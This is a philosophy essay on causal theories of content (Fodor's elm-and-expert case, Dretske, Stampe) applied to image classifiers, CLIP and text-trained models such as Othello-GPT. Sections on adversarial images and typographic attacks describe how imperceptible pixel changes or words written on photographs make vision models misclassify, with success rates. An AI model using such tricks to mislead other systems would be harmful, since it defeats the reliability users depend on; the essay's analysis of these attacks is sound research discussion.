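In *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor (1994) extended and revised the view of mind and meaning he had been developing since 1975. The title refers to Putnam's case of a man who knows that elms and beeches are different trees but cannot tell them apart. According to LINGUIST List's *Rev*, a review of the book, the man seems to be in the same state when he thinks "elm" as when he thinks "beech", yet his thoughts are about different trees.

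For a causal theory, the case resembles that of jade. If the man relies only on his own eyes, beeches cause ELM as readily as elms do, and neither law depends asymmetrically on the other. But he can show the tree to a botanist, and think ELM if she says "elm" and BEECH if she says "beech". With her help, elms cause him to think ELM and beeches don't.

Fodor held that the man uses the botanist as an instrument. People use thermometers to measure temperatures and telescopes to detect stars, and nobody supposes that a thought about a star is about the telescope. The botanist has thoughts of her own, but they make no difference to her role in the causal chain, which is to give answers that vary with the trees.

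Fodor treated theories in the same way. An astronomer may need a lot of physics to get from a mark on a photographic plate to the thought that there is a star. The physics helps to connect the star with the thought, but it doesn't become part of what the thought means. Another astronomer, with a different instrument and different beliefs about light, can think of the same star, which fits Fodor's informational atomism.

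If he is right, the botanist plays the same role for elms as paint remover does for zebras. With her help, beeches can stop causing ELM while elms go on causing it. So the man makes a mistake when he looks at a beech without asking her and thinks ELM.

An obvious objection is that the man consults a botanist, and not a plumber, because he wants to know whether the tree is an elm, and that desire is already about elms. Fodor could answer that the desire explains how elms come to be connected to ELM, while the content of ELM depends only on the connection. This is consistent, but the theory must then describe the connection without using the desire to decide which experts count. If the botanist had mixed up the two names, the man's ELM would respond to beeches, and we would like to say that she had misled him, not that ELM had come to mean beech.

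In 1997 Cummins turned his point about LOCKE's stored knowledge into a more general objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises. On a causal theory, a system must be able to detect dogs to have a representation of them. If detecting dogs takes knowledge of tails and fur, the system would need a set of representations before it could acquire any. This argument seems to me weaker than it looks, because it applies to a wide range of objects but not necessarily to all. A creature that could detect a few colours and shapes without any theory could use those representations to acquire others. Fodor would still have to explain why the first representations are about distant colours and shapes rather than the stimulation of the retina, since the creature could not yet rely on a theory or on experts such as botanists.

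### What Fodor changed in 1994

Before 1994, Fodor held that thoughts have narrow content as well as ordinary content. Narrow content depends only on what is in the head, so a person on Earth and an exact duplicate on Twin Earth share it even though one thinks about H₂O and the other about XYZ. In *The Elm and the Expert* he gave up both narrow content and the requirement of an actual cause, which left only the lawful relation between a mental state and the thing it represents. On this view, a person's concept ELM means elm because of how elms would affect it, whether or not that person has ever met one.

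Fodor believed that thinking is computation, and that computation depends only on the form of symbols. If content is a relation to distant things, something has to keep the symbols in the head matched to their content. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997) examines his answer. Fodor compared the connection between symbols and content with the connection between looking like a dollar bill and being one, which is reliable because the police arrest counterfeiters. Given this comparison, one would expect him to identify mechanisms that make the connection between symbols and content reliable.

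Brook and Stainton object that Fodor mostly explains why he doesn't need a mechanism. Oedipus, for instance, has two symbols for one woman, JOCASTA and MOTHER, and doesn't know that they refer to the same person. Fodor replied that such cases are rare accidents and that Twin Earth cases do not occur at all. If he is right, a mechanism would have nothing to prevent. Brook and Stainton set aside the case of elms and beeches, which seems to suit Fodor better because the botanist does the sort of work that the police do.

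Brook and Stainton also argue that Fodor moved between two notions of information. On the causal notion, a state is about what actually caused it. On the nomic notion, which he officially adopted, it is about what would cause it. His treatment of Oedipus works on the causal notion, since one woman caused both symbols. The nomic notion would require a single disposition that gives both symbols the same content, and they cannot think of one. They add that a disposition must make an observable difference to what a person would do. The man with the botanist can meet this requirement, because he would sort elms and beeches differently after asking her.

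Brook and Stainton's most serious objection uses an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear, so laws about what causes RABBIT cannot settle which of the two the symbol means. Fodor proposed to settle it by looking at which inferences a person accepts. Nobody accepts that one thing is both a rabbit and the front half of a rabbit. But an undetached ear is part of both, so a person whose symbols meant undetached parts would sometimes apply both symbols to the same thing. Brook and Stainton reply that this shows a difference in how the person handles symbols, and that Fodor hasn't explained what ties it to a difference in meaning. His proposal also brings inference back into a theory that was supposed to do without it.

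They suggest that Fodor should look at the causal details instead, since rabbits and rabbit parts have different causal powers. That may solve Quine's problem, but it makes Fodor's view of experts harder to defend. If the details of the causal connection can affect content, he has to explain why it makes no difference whether elms cause ELM through a person's own eyes or through a botanist.

### When content can reach past a link

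The botanist can connect ELM with elms only if her answers depend on what kind of trees they are. If she called every tree an elm, ELM would carry no information about elms through her, however much the man trusted her. Likewise, an image on the retina, an array of pixels or a string of text can connect a state with zebras only if zebras make a difference to it.

That is not enough, since the single pattern P depended on zebras and ZEBRA still did not represent anything beyond P. The man must also have other ways of finding out about elms, such as a second botanist, a field guide or a test on the leaves. Elms are then what these sources have in common, and he could lose any one source without losing his connection to elms.

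Finally, he must be ready to give up a route that misleads him. If his botanist mixes up the names and he finds the field guide and the other botanists contradict her, he should stop relying on her and go on applying ELM to elms. If he sided with her against all the other evidence, it would be more plausible that his ELM meant "whatever this botanist calls an elm". He need not understand how any of the routes works, just as people saw zebras long before anyone knew about retinas.

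Neander and Dretske can explain this readiness to drop an unreliable cue by what the system is for. Fodor has to explain it by the person's current dispositions, which is why the comparison with Pavlov's dog remains awkward for him. The dog can smell meat as well as hear the bell, and if food stops following the bell, the dog will in time ignore the bell and go on salivating at meat. The dog therefore shows the same readiness, even though its salivation is not a thought about food.

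## Does an image-recognition network represent zebras or patterns of pixels?

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. It is a simpler test for causal theories than a zoo visitor because it has only one kind of input and no beliefs about zoos or paint, and researchers can measure every step between its input and its response. Suppose developers train a classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled categories, including zebra. After training, one output unit becomes highly active when the network processes a photograph of a zebra. Let ZEBRA be this unit's high activation.

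### From the animal to the unit

Light from a zebra enters a camera, which records it as an array of pixels. Software shrinks the array to a standard size, often 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, and the network's layers turn these values into activations. The array is the proximal stimulus, so we can ask why ZEBRA should represent the animal and not the array. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that machine learning researchers usually call any useful encoding of the input a representation, without explaining what fixes its content.

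Researchers who want to explain a classifier's output often start with the pixels. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), for example, uses a causal model with only two steps: outside factors determine the pixels, and the pixels determine the output. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) adds that classifiers work "over data, not over what the image represents". This is a sensible way to find out which pixels mattered, but it can't show that ZEBRA is about pixels. Similarly, describing human vision from the retina inwards would not show that people think only about their retinas.

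Fodor's argument that ZEBRA doesn't represent the proximal stimulus fails here, at least as he stated it. He argued that no fixed, finite set of stimuli connects zebras with ZEBRA, because people can always learn new signs of a zebra. A classifier of this size has 150,528 input values. If each can take 256 levels, the number of possible arrays is finite, at 256 to the power of 150,528. Once training is over, each array either causes ZEBRA or doesn't. The set of arrays that cause ZEBRA is therefore fixed and finite, and those arrays would still cause it if zebras had brown coats.

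Fodor could reply that this set is too miscellaneous to figure in a law, since we can describe it only by listing its members or by mentioning the network's response. That is plausible, but Adams and Aizawa's answer applies here too. Even if the set can't figure in a law, that wouldn't make the zebra law basic.

### A learning period with a definite end

Stampe's formula needs conditions in which only zebras would cause ZEBRA. For a classifier, we can describe promising conditions without mentioning content, for instance by requiring that the photographs come from the same sources as the training photographs. But classifiers make mistakes even then. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, put the correct category first for 76 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs. Newer classifiers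 do better, but a single horse that causes ZEBRA in these conditions would make the formula fail. The theorist would have to narrow the conditions until no mistakes remained, which brings back Cummins's charge of circularity.

Dretske's learning period works better for classifiers than it did for people. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, but a classifier's training ends when its developers make their last change to the weights. The developers choose when to stop, and they can resume training later. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, trained one network on two sets of images and then trained it further on one of them. Still, any given response comes either before or after the last change.

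Fodor's main objection was that a painted mule would have caused ZEBRA during the lessons too. With a network, developers can test this by saving copies of the weights during training and later running a photograph of a painted mule through each copy. If the mule is well painted, the later copies would probably respond with ZEBRA. Dretske could answer that the photograph would have been labeled "mule" if it had been in the training set, so training would have corrected the response. But this answer makes the content depend on the label, and so perhaps on the person who chose it.

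### What the labels contribute

The training procedure treats a label as a number, but a person chose that number because the photograph seemed to show a zebra, and that person's thought already had content. If ZEBRA means zebra only because the labellers meant zebra, its content is derived, like that of the bell on the bus.

A causal theorist can treat the labellers as Fodor treated the botanist, and say that their thoughts helped to connect zebras with ZEBRA but do not fix its content. Suppose a zoo fools the labellers into labelling a hundred photographs of painted mules "zebra". Training then strengthens the network's response to these photographs just as it does for photographs of real zebras. If the labellers' intentions fix the content, the network is wrong about the mules, but if training fixes it without their intentions, the network seems to be right, and ZEBRA covers painted mules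 too. We would naturally say that the labels were wrong because the labellers were trying to pick out zebras, but a theorist who wants underived content can't use that reason.

Some networks, such as DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, learn without labels. DINOv2 learned from photographs alone, by producing similar activations for different views of the same picture and filling in hidden parts. Its inner states don't depend on anyone sorting the photographs into kinds, although people did choose which photographs to use. But its training didn't treat confusing a mule with a zebra as an error. A theorist who wants to avoid relying on labelers' intentions therefore has to find some other standard by which a response to a mule is wrong.

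Landau and Keren recommend the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that learning and design, like evolution, can give a state a function. One could then say that ZEBRA has the function of responding to zebras because doing so reduced the network's errors during training. This explanation is causal and doesn't rely on anyone's intentions. However, responding to photographs labelled "zebra" also reduced the errors, as did responding to the patterns those photographs share.

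### The painted mule as a photograph

Suppose a photograph of the painted mule causes ZEBRA. On Fodor's theory, this is a mistake if mules cause ZEBRA only because zebras do, and zebras don't cause it because mules do. If we changed the weights so that photographs of zebras activated the antelope unit instead, a photograph of a well-painted mule would presumably activate that unit too. So far, then, the law connecting mules to ZEBRA depends on the law connecting zebras to ZEBRA.

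The mule law must also be able to fail while the zebra law survives. If the mule's long ears are visible, developers could train the network further on painted mules labelled "mule", until mules stopped causing ZEBRA and zebras still did. But they could equally give the zebras a new label and keep ZEBRA for the mules. The parent at the zoo is already disposed to stop applying ZEBRA to an animal if its stripes come off, whereas the classifier processes a single photograph and can't test the paint. It is like the gem dealer who can't distinguish two kinds of jade, so nothing in its present responses clearly makes the mule law depend on the zebra law rather than the reverse.

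A network gives us a way to measure how large a change is, which Fodor lacked. We could compare how far the weights must move to exclude painted mules with how far they must move to exclude zebras and keep the mules, all without knowing what ZEBRA means. If excluding the mules took a much smaller change, that would be some evidence that the mule law depends on the zebra law. But the comparison might show the opposite, and a defender of Fodor would still have to explain why distance in weights is the distance that matters for content.

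### Stripes or the shape of a horse?

Experiments can show which properties of a photographed object cause a network's response. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether classifiers rely more on an object's shape or on its texture, the repeating pattern of its surface. They made 1,280 images, each combining the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed these to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, and counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People gave the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, but ResNet-50, one of the four networks, did so only 22.1 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on versions of the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture was no longer a useful clue. This network gave the shape 81 per cent of the time.

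The test's 16 categories did not include zebras, but if the result extends to them, a sofa with zebra-like stripes might have caused the representation ZEBRA in a classifier of that period.

Later studies have questioned the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, noted that the texture filled the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on icons of object outlines. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of clue at a time. When they smoothed away texture, ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy. When they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts, it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. The same kind of network, trained with a more modern method, kept 62 per cent.

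*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture around the object raised a standard network's shape score about as much as training on stylised pictures did.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which textures the 2018 images showed. They made clearer examples of shapes and textures from a collection of 6,000 pictures, and measured how highly a network ranked the correct category for each. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the older images, where 0.5 means no preference. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models, which learned from much larger collections, preferred shape. The dispute is not quite over, since *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still reports that standard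 networks favour texture. But it tested them on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, the kind of test the critics distrust.

We therefore can't assume that ZEBRA in a current network responds only to stripes. Even if it did, this would not show that it represents pixels, because the stripes are on the animal and so are as far from the network as the zebra is. If ZEBRA represents striped things, the network makes no mistake about the photograph of the painted mule, because the mule is striped. But Garson treats the question of which property of the distant object ZEBRA represents as a separate problem.

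### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one altered to make a network misclassify it. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a photograph of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon, with 99.3 per cent confidence, after a change too small for people to see. Images altered to fool one network often fooled others too, and often in the same way, although researchers had at first expected each alteration to work only on the network it was designed for.

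Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an explanation. They argued that photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that do help to predict what is in them. To state this precisely for two categories, let *y* be +1 if an image *x* belongs to the first category and −1 if it belongs to the second. Let *f*(*x*) measure how strongly a pattern is present, scaled so that its average is zero. Then:

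The pattern is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an opponent makes the worst permitted small change to every image.

A pattern can be useful without being robust. For example, a faint grain might be common in photographs of zebras and rare in photographs of horses. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use the grain like any other clue, so adding it to a photograph of a horse can make the classifier respond with ZEBRA.

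To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training photograph slightly so that a standard network put it in the wrong category, and then gave it that category's label. A picture might still look like a cat to a person but now be labelled "dog". In the harder version of the experiment, each category always received the same wrong label, so the visible clues were systematically misleading. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs. It classified 43.7 per cent of them correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a network trained normally. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, the new network classified 63.3 per cent correctly.

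The new network could hardly have learned this from the visible clues, so the tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the labelled category. But Ilyas and colleagues noted that this doesn't explain every adversarial image, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes images that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular network's weights.

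### Is the network wrong about an adversarial image?

Suppose someone alters a photograph of a horse so that it causes ZEBRA, although it still looks like a horse to us. One could say that the network has made no mistake, because ZEBRA means a pattern of pixels that the altered photograph contains. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues seems to support this view, because it suggests that the pattern is often present in the image and correlates with the category.

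Whether this view works depends on what the pattern is. If it is just whatever pixel array causes ZEBRA, then ZEBRA can never be false. The network would be right about the altered horse, but also about every ordinary horse it labeled a zebra. This is the crude causal theory applied to pixels instead of animals. For an adversarial bug, there may be no better description of the pattern than "whatever causes ZEBRA", because the pattern doesn't reliably correlate with anything outside the network.

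The defender could instead pick out a pattern we can describe independently, such as the faint grain. ZEBRA could then be false, because it might occur without the grain. But the network also responds to stripes, ears and leg shapes. In the simple model Ilyas and colleagues use, a classifier multiplies the strength of each pattern by a weight and adds up the results, so no single pattern has to be present. The patterns are alike in helping to predict the label "zebra", and they usually do so because zebras produce them in photographs.

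The grain is therefore a clue to zebras, just as stripes are, and it can mislead, as the stripes on the painted mule do. The experiment suggests that the altered horse is more like a painted mule than a case of random disturbance, but it does not show that the network's response is correct.

Buckner raises the possibility that some of the patterns networks use are artefacts of how they process data, not properties of the things in the photographs. Such patterns would be like a lens flare, which may help us predict that there was a bright light but is not part of the scene. If ZEBRA depended mostly on artefacts, it would be harder to argue that it represents a property of the animal.

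He also discusses an experiment in which Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess how a machine had labelled adversarial images. People did better than chance on most of the images. Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks detect some of the same resemblances as people, but can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is. That would support a third possible content for ZEBRA, things that look like zebras. This content fits a classifier that receives one photograph at a time better than either "zebra" or "pixel pattern" does. Applying ZEBRA to the painted mule would then be correct, but applying it to an altered horse that doesn't look like a zebra would still be a mistake.

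Stampe can count the network's response to the altered horse as a mistake only if the alteration is a departure from optimal conditions. We can state this condition without mentioning content, by requiring that nobody has chosen the pixels to change the network's response. But this does not exclude ordinary errors or painted mules, so he would still need to appeal to the network's function.

Fodor must claim that altered images of horses cause ZEBRA only because zebras do. Part of the evidence favours him. When Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that contained mostly robust patterns, the networks still recognised ordinary photographs well and were harder to fool. So a network can largely lose its response to altered images while keeping its response to ordinary ones. It seems harder to remove the response to ordinary photographs of zebras while keeping the response to altered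 images, because a network that still responds to the non-robust patterns will also respond to many photographs of zebras, which contain those patterns too.

This is roughly what asymmetric dependence predicts. But the comparison is between networks with different training, while Fodor's theory concerns how laws depend on one another in one system at one time. The comparison also doesn't show that the laws about pixel arrays depend on the zebra law.

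### When a network responds to the word "zebra"

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model it trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. One part of CLIP processes images and another processes text. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some units in the image part respond to the same subject in very different forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and a picture of the word "spider".

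A unit like this for zebras would respond to photographs of zebras, to cartoons of them and to the written word. That resembles a human concept more closely than a response to stripes does. It also makes the proximal reading less attractive, since a photograph of a zebra and the word "zebra" have almost no pixels in common. But Goh and colleagues warned against reading too much into such units. The unit for Donald Trump also responds, more weakly, to Mike Pence, and they preferred to compare these units to topics. If so, the zebra unit might represent something like "zebras and things associated with them".

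The response to words also causes errors. Goh and colleagues wrote a word eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and checked how CLIP's image part classified them. It misclassified 95.4 per cent of the photographs as waste containers when the word was "trash", and 62.2 per cent as great white sharks when the word was "shark". The writing changed only about 8 per cent of the pixels. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the research, reports that handwriting on a piece of paper can also cause such errors.

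More recent models have the same weakness. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) notes that several vision-language models, including LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL, use CLIP's image encoder to answer questions about pictures. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading writing reduced accuracy by 26 per cent on average.

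Dretske's parent also saw the word "Zebras" on the sign by the pen. It isn't a mistake for the parent to think of zebras because of the sign, but it is a mistake to judge that the mule in the pen is a zebra. Likewise, it may not be an error for CLIP's unit to respond to a picture of the word. The error occurs when the system uses this activation to classify the mule in the picture as a zebra. This distinction doesn't apply to a plain classifier, in which a high activation is itself the classification.

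Fodor's theory requires that the written word "zebra" cause ZEBRA only because zebras do. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a method for finding the components through which writing affects CLIP's image encoder and weakening their influence while the model is running. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* reports that a similar intervention improves the recognition of objects in pictures with misleading writing. So weakening the effect of words can leave the effect of objects in place.

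But Fodor also needs words to lose their effect if zebras lose theirs. Greenberg's objection about the blind visitor applies again here, because disabling the components that only pictures use might leave the response to words intact. We have to speculate about how far these mechanisms overlap in people, but researchers could test the overlap in CLIP by disabling the components for pictures instead of the ones for words.

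Networks also make Fodor's problem with electrodes more pressing. Goh and colleagues directly increased the activation of individual units while the network received a blank image, to test the units' effects. Surgeons rarely stimulate the neurons for a particular concept, but researchers can activate any unit in a network whenever they like.

### Does sight help?

A zebra in front of a camera helps to cause the pixels in the photograph, whatever anybody believes about the animal. Stampe's account of the object of a representation therefore applies directly to the photograph, as it did to the picture of Judy. It is less clear how the account applies to a sentence that reaches a network through the beliefs of many writers, since a person can write "There is a zebra in the pen" when there has never been one there.

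The network, however, receives only the array of pixels, so the distality problem remains. The camera explains why the photograph is of a zebra, but not whether the network's activation represents zebras or patterns of pixels. The same question arises for a model trained on text, whose activations might represent things in the world or only strings of text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient to give a model's inner states the connection to the world that reference requires.

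A vision-language model learns about zebras from both pictures and words, so it could in principle use one source to correct the other. A person who sees a mule behind a sign that says "Zebras" can conclude that the sign is wrong, but CLIP's image encoder often follows the writing instead. If a system generally ignored whichever source misled it, we would have a better reason to say that its states represent the animal on which both sources depend. Having two kinds of input does not by itself give a system this ability.

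Landau and Keren argue that finding similar patterns of activation in two models can't show what those patterns represent. Models trained on images and models trained on text become more alike as they grow, and they say proponents of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis take this as evidence that both approach a model of the same reality. Researchers test for the similarity by checking whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. In both models, the activations for zebras might be closer to those for horses than to those for cars, but the models' states could still be about the animals, their appearance or the data that people have collected about them. Landau and Keren add that much of the reported similarity disappeared when Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for the greater number of chance correlations in larger models.

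## What connects the states of a text-trained model to things in the world?

A text-trained model has no camera, but zebras can still affect it through what people write. They influenced some of its training text, and they may also influence what a user types into the trained model.

### Two routes from zebras to the model

On the training route, people see zebras and write about them, and what they write shapes the model's weights. Zebras also affect the weights through fine-tuning, because a rater who has seen zebras will mark down an answer that says they have spots.

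On the in-use route, a zebra affects the prompt. Suppose a zoo visitor types, "There's a striped animal like a small horse in this pen. What is it?" The zebra causes the visitor to type this, and the prompt causes a pattern of activation in the model. Let ZEBRA be the feature that text about zebras activates.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue, against sceptics, that cats do indirectly cause a model's activations about cats, because cats cause text about cats and that text causes the activations. This argument doesn't separate the role of the training text from that of the prompt. The training text explains why the word "zebra" produces one pattern of activation rather than another, but we need the prompt to explain why that pattern occurs at a particular time. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, likewise distinguishes the contents stored in a network's weights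 from the contents of its activations.

The in-use route may lead back to one particular animal, while the training route leads back to many zebras, most of them now dead. If someone who had never been near a zebra typed the visitor's exact question, only the training route would connect ZEBRA with zebras. A model trained last year has no training route to a new species that biologists named last week, but a visitor could still describe the animal in a prompt.

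If the animal in the pen is a painted mule and the visitor types "I'm looking at a zebra", the model receives the same text as it would if the animal were a zebra, so nothing in the model can respond to the difference. But if the visitor describes the animal and mentions its long ears, the prompt contains a clue that the visitor has missed, and the model may answer that the animal is a mule. So the in-use route can carry more information about the animal than the visitor's belief does.

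Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that a causal theory should allow more than one causal pattern. Their example is the barometer, whose reading carries information about a storm that did not cause it. Similarly, when a model receives the sentence "The barometer is falling fast", its activations may carry information about tonight's storm, which cannot have caused them because it hasn't happened yet.

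### Tools, web pages and images

Current models receive more than a user's words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes "agents", systems that connect a language model to external tools and databases. A program might search the web and add a page to the prompt, or read an instrument and add the measurement.

A web page about zebras and a thermometer reading from the zebra house both reach the model as text tokens, but they have different causes. The page's content usually depends on what its writer believed, while the reading need not depend on anyone's beliefs about the temperature. The air warms the sensor, the sensor produces a number, and a program copies the number into the prompt. People designed the thermometer and chose its units, but people also design the telescopes astronomers use. A model without a sensor of its own can therefore have a causal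 connection to the world that doesn't pass through another mind.

Many models also accept images, which connect them to things in the world through a camera, just as they connect an image classifier. The same problem about pixels then arises. Such models are not strictly text-trained.

Tool results and images usually don't change the model's weights. They can explain what caused ZEBRA on a given occasion, but not why the word "zebra" causes it at all, unless developers later use them for training. It is a separate question whether any of these links is enough to give ZEBRA its content, and that question arises only if the links have some effect on the activations.

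### Reading and editing activations

Researchers look for such traces with a probe, a small classifier whose only input is a model's activations. They record the activations for many inputs, train the probe to use them to predict a property of each input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and test it on new inputs. A linear probe only multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. If a probe predicts the property well, the activations carry information about that property.

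However, the model might not use this information. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a probe could mislead us about a model that receives lists of moves in a board game. The activations might only record the moves, and the probe might learn the rules during its own training and use them to compute the state of the board. One precaution is to apply the same kind of probe to an untrained network. If the probe does nearly as well there, its success on the trained model is weak evidence about what that model has learned.

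A stronger test is intervention, in which researchers edit the activation and observe the output. After "I ate these", a language model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers edit the part of the activation that a probe classifies as plural so that the probe classifies it as singular, and "apple" becomes more likely, then the model uses that part to choose the word. Millière and Buckner call the two requirements the information condition (the activation carries the information) and the use condition (the model uses it).

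Millière and Buckner also describe a way to investigate errors. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. Researchers can check whether the probe reads the activation as plural, and whether changing it to singular corrects the verb. If both happen, the wrong verb came from a wrong inner state. But Millière and Buckner add that this is evidence of misrepresentation only if a theory has already determined what the state is supposed to represent. So the experiment can't solve the disjunction problem. It can show that ZEBRA led a model to give a false answer about a painted mule, but not that ZEBRA means zebra rather than zebra-or-painted-mule.

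### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with each move represented as one of 60 text tokens. The model received no rules and no picture of the board. One version learned from tournament games, and another learned from 20 million games that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. The second version's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorization cannot explain this success, because when the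 researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on games the model had not seen was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. A slightly more complex probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time on the model trained on random games, but about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network.

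Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that a linear probe also works if it is trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. Any probe can detect only the categories that researchers have thought of, so an accurate probe for black discs does not show that any state of the model is about black discs as such.

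To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the moves the model ranked highest with the moves legal on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that cannot. Errors averaged 0.12 per position in the first group and 0.06 in the second, compared with about 2.7 and 2.6 if the edits had had no effect. So the model uses these states to choose its moves, even for boards that no game could produce.

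It is less clear that the states connect the model with anything outside the text. The list of moves completely determines the board, so the prompt already contains all the information about the board, in a less convenient form. A program generated the 20 million random games by selecting legal moves, so no physical board or discs played a part in causing the text. The experiment shows that training on text can produce states that track what the text describes, and that the model relies on them, but not that these states are about physical boards. The probes were less accurate on the version trained on games from real tournaments.

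In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the study with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. They report that all seven models learned the board layout and that their board features were very similar. This makes it unlikely that the original result was peculiar to one network.

### A bag of rules

Othello-GPT has eight layers, and so only eight steps in which to build one result on another. It therefore can't update the board after each move of a long game, as a person reading the list of moves probably would. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin et al., 2024), an interim report, gives evidence that the model combines many local rules. One rule is roughly that if somebody has played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then the discs on B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and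 other rules then correct it in later layers. Some units respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early in a game.

Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the model also uses a single compact procedure, but their best guess was that it uses only these rules. On a causal theory, a model that uses only these rules could still represent the board, though some readers take the finding as evidence that it doesn't. A tracker recognises zebras by many unreliable signs and can still think of the animal. On this view, representation depends on whether the signs lead to the same state whenever the same thing is there.

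### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They first explained why predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a model has information about the board. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that always allowed all seven columns would propose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, without any information about the board.

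For their main experiment, they took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, computed routes between them on a street map, and turned each route into a list of directions. They trained language models on these lists, and another model on routes that wandered at random. The models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every predicted turn was possible, and probes identified the current intersection in 91 to 99 per cent of cases.

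Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated different routes to the same intersection alike. Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination can take the same streets from there, however they arrived. A perfect model would score 1 on this test. The models trained on efficient routes scored 0.10 or less, and the model trained on random routes scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-route model's directions, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. A map they drew from correct directions, with random errors added at the model's error rate, looked much more like Manhattan.

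Detours also affected the models very differently. The model trained on the shortest routes produced a valid route 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 69 per cent when the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with random ones, and to 8 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent. The model trained on random routes still produced a valid route 97 per cent of the time with half of its turns replaced.

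Othello-GPT showed a similar contrast. The version trained on random games did well on the new tests, but the version trained on tournament games usually treated two openings that lead to the same board as if they led to different boards. Yet Li and colleagues' probes had decoded the board from this version with an error rate below 10 per cent.

These results bear on the distality problem. Two lists of directions that end at the same corner are different proximal stimuli with one distant thing in common. If a model allows different turns after one list than after the other, its behaviour still depends on the list and not only on the corner, even though a probe can identify the corner from its activations. The activations then carry information about the corner that the model doesn't consistently use as information about one place. The random-route model's success at detours suggests that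 consistent use depends partly on the training data, which for that model included many more ways of reaching each corner.

### Cities and dates in Llama-2

A sequence of Othello moves determines the state of the board, but ordinary text rarely determines what caused it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2024 experiment that is closer to the ordinary case. Shai and colleagues trained models on sequences of symbols generated by a process with hidden states, and the symbols were only probabilistic evidence of those states. The models' activations came to reflect how probable each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. So a model that only predicts symbols can acquire information about an unobserved cause, at least when the process is simple and artificial.

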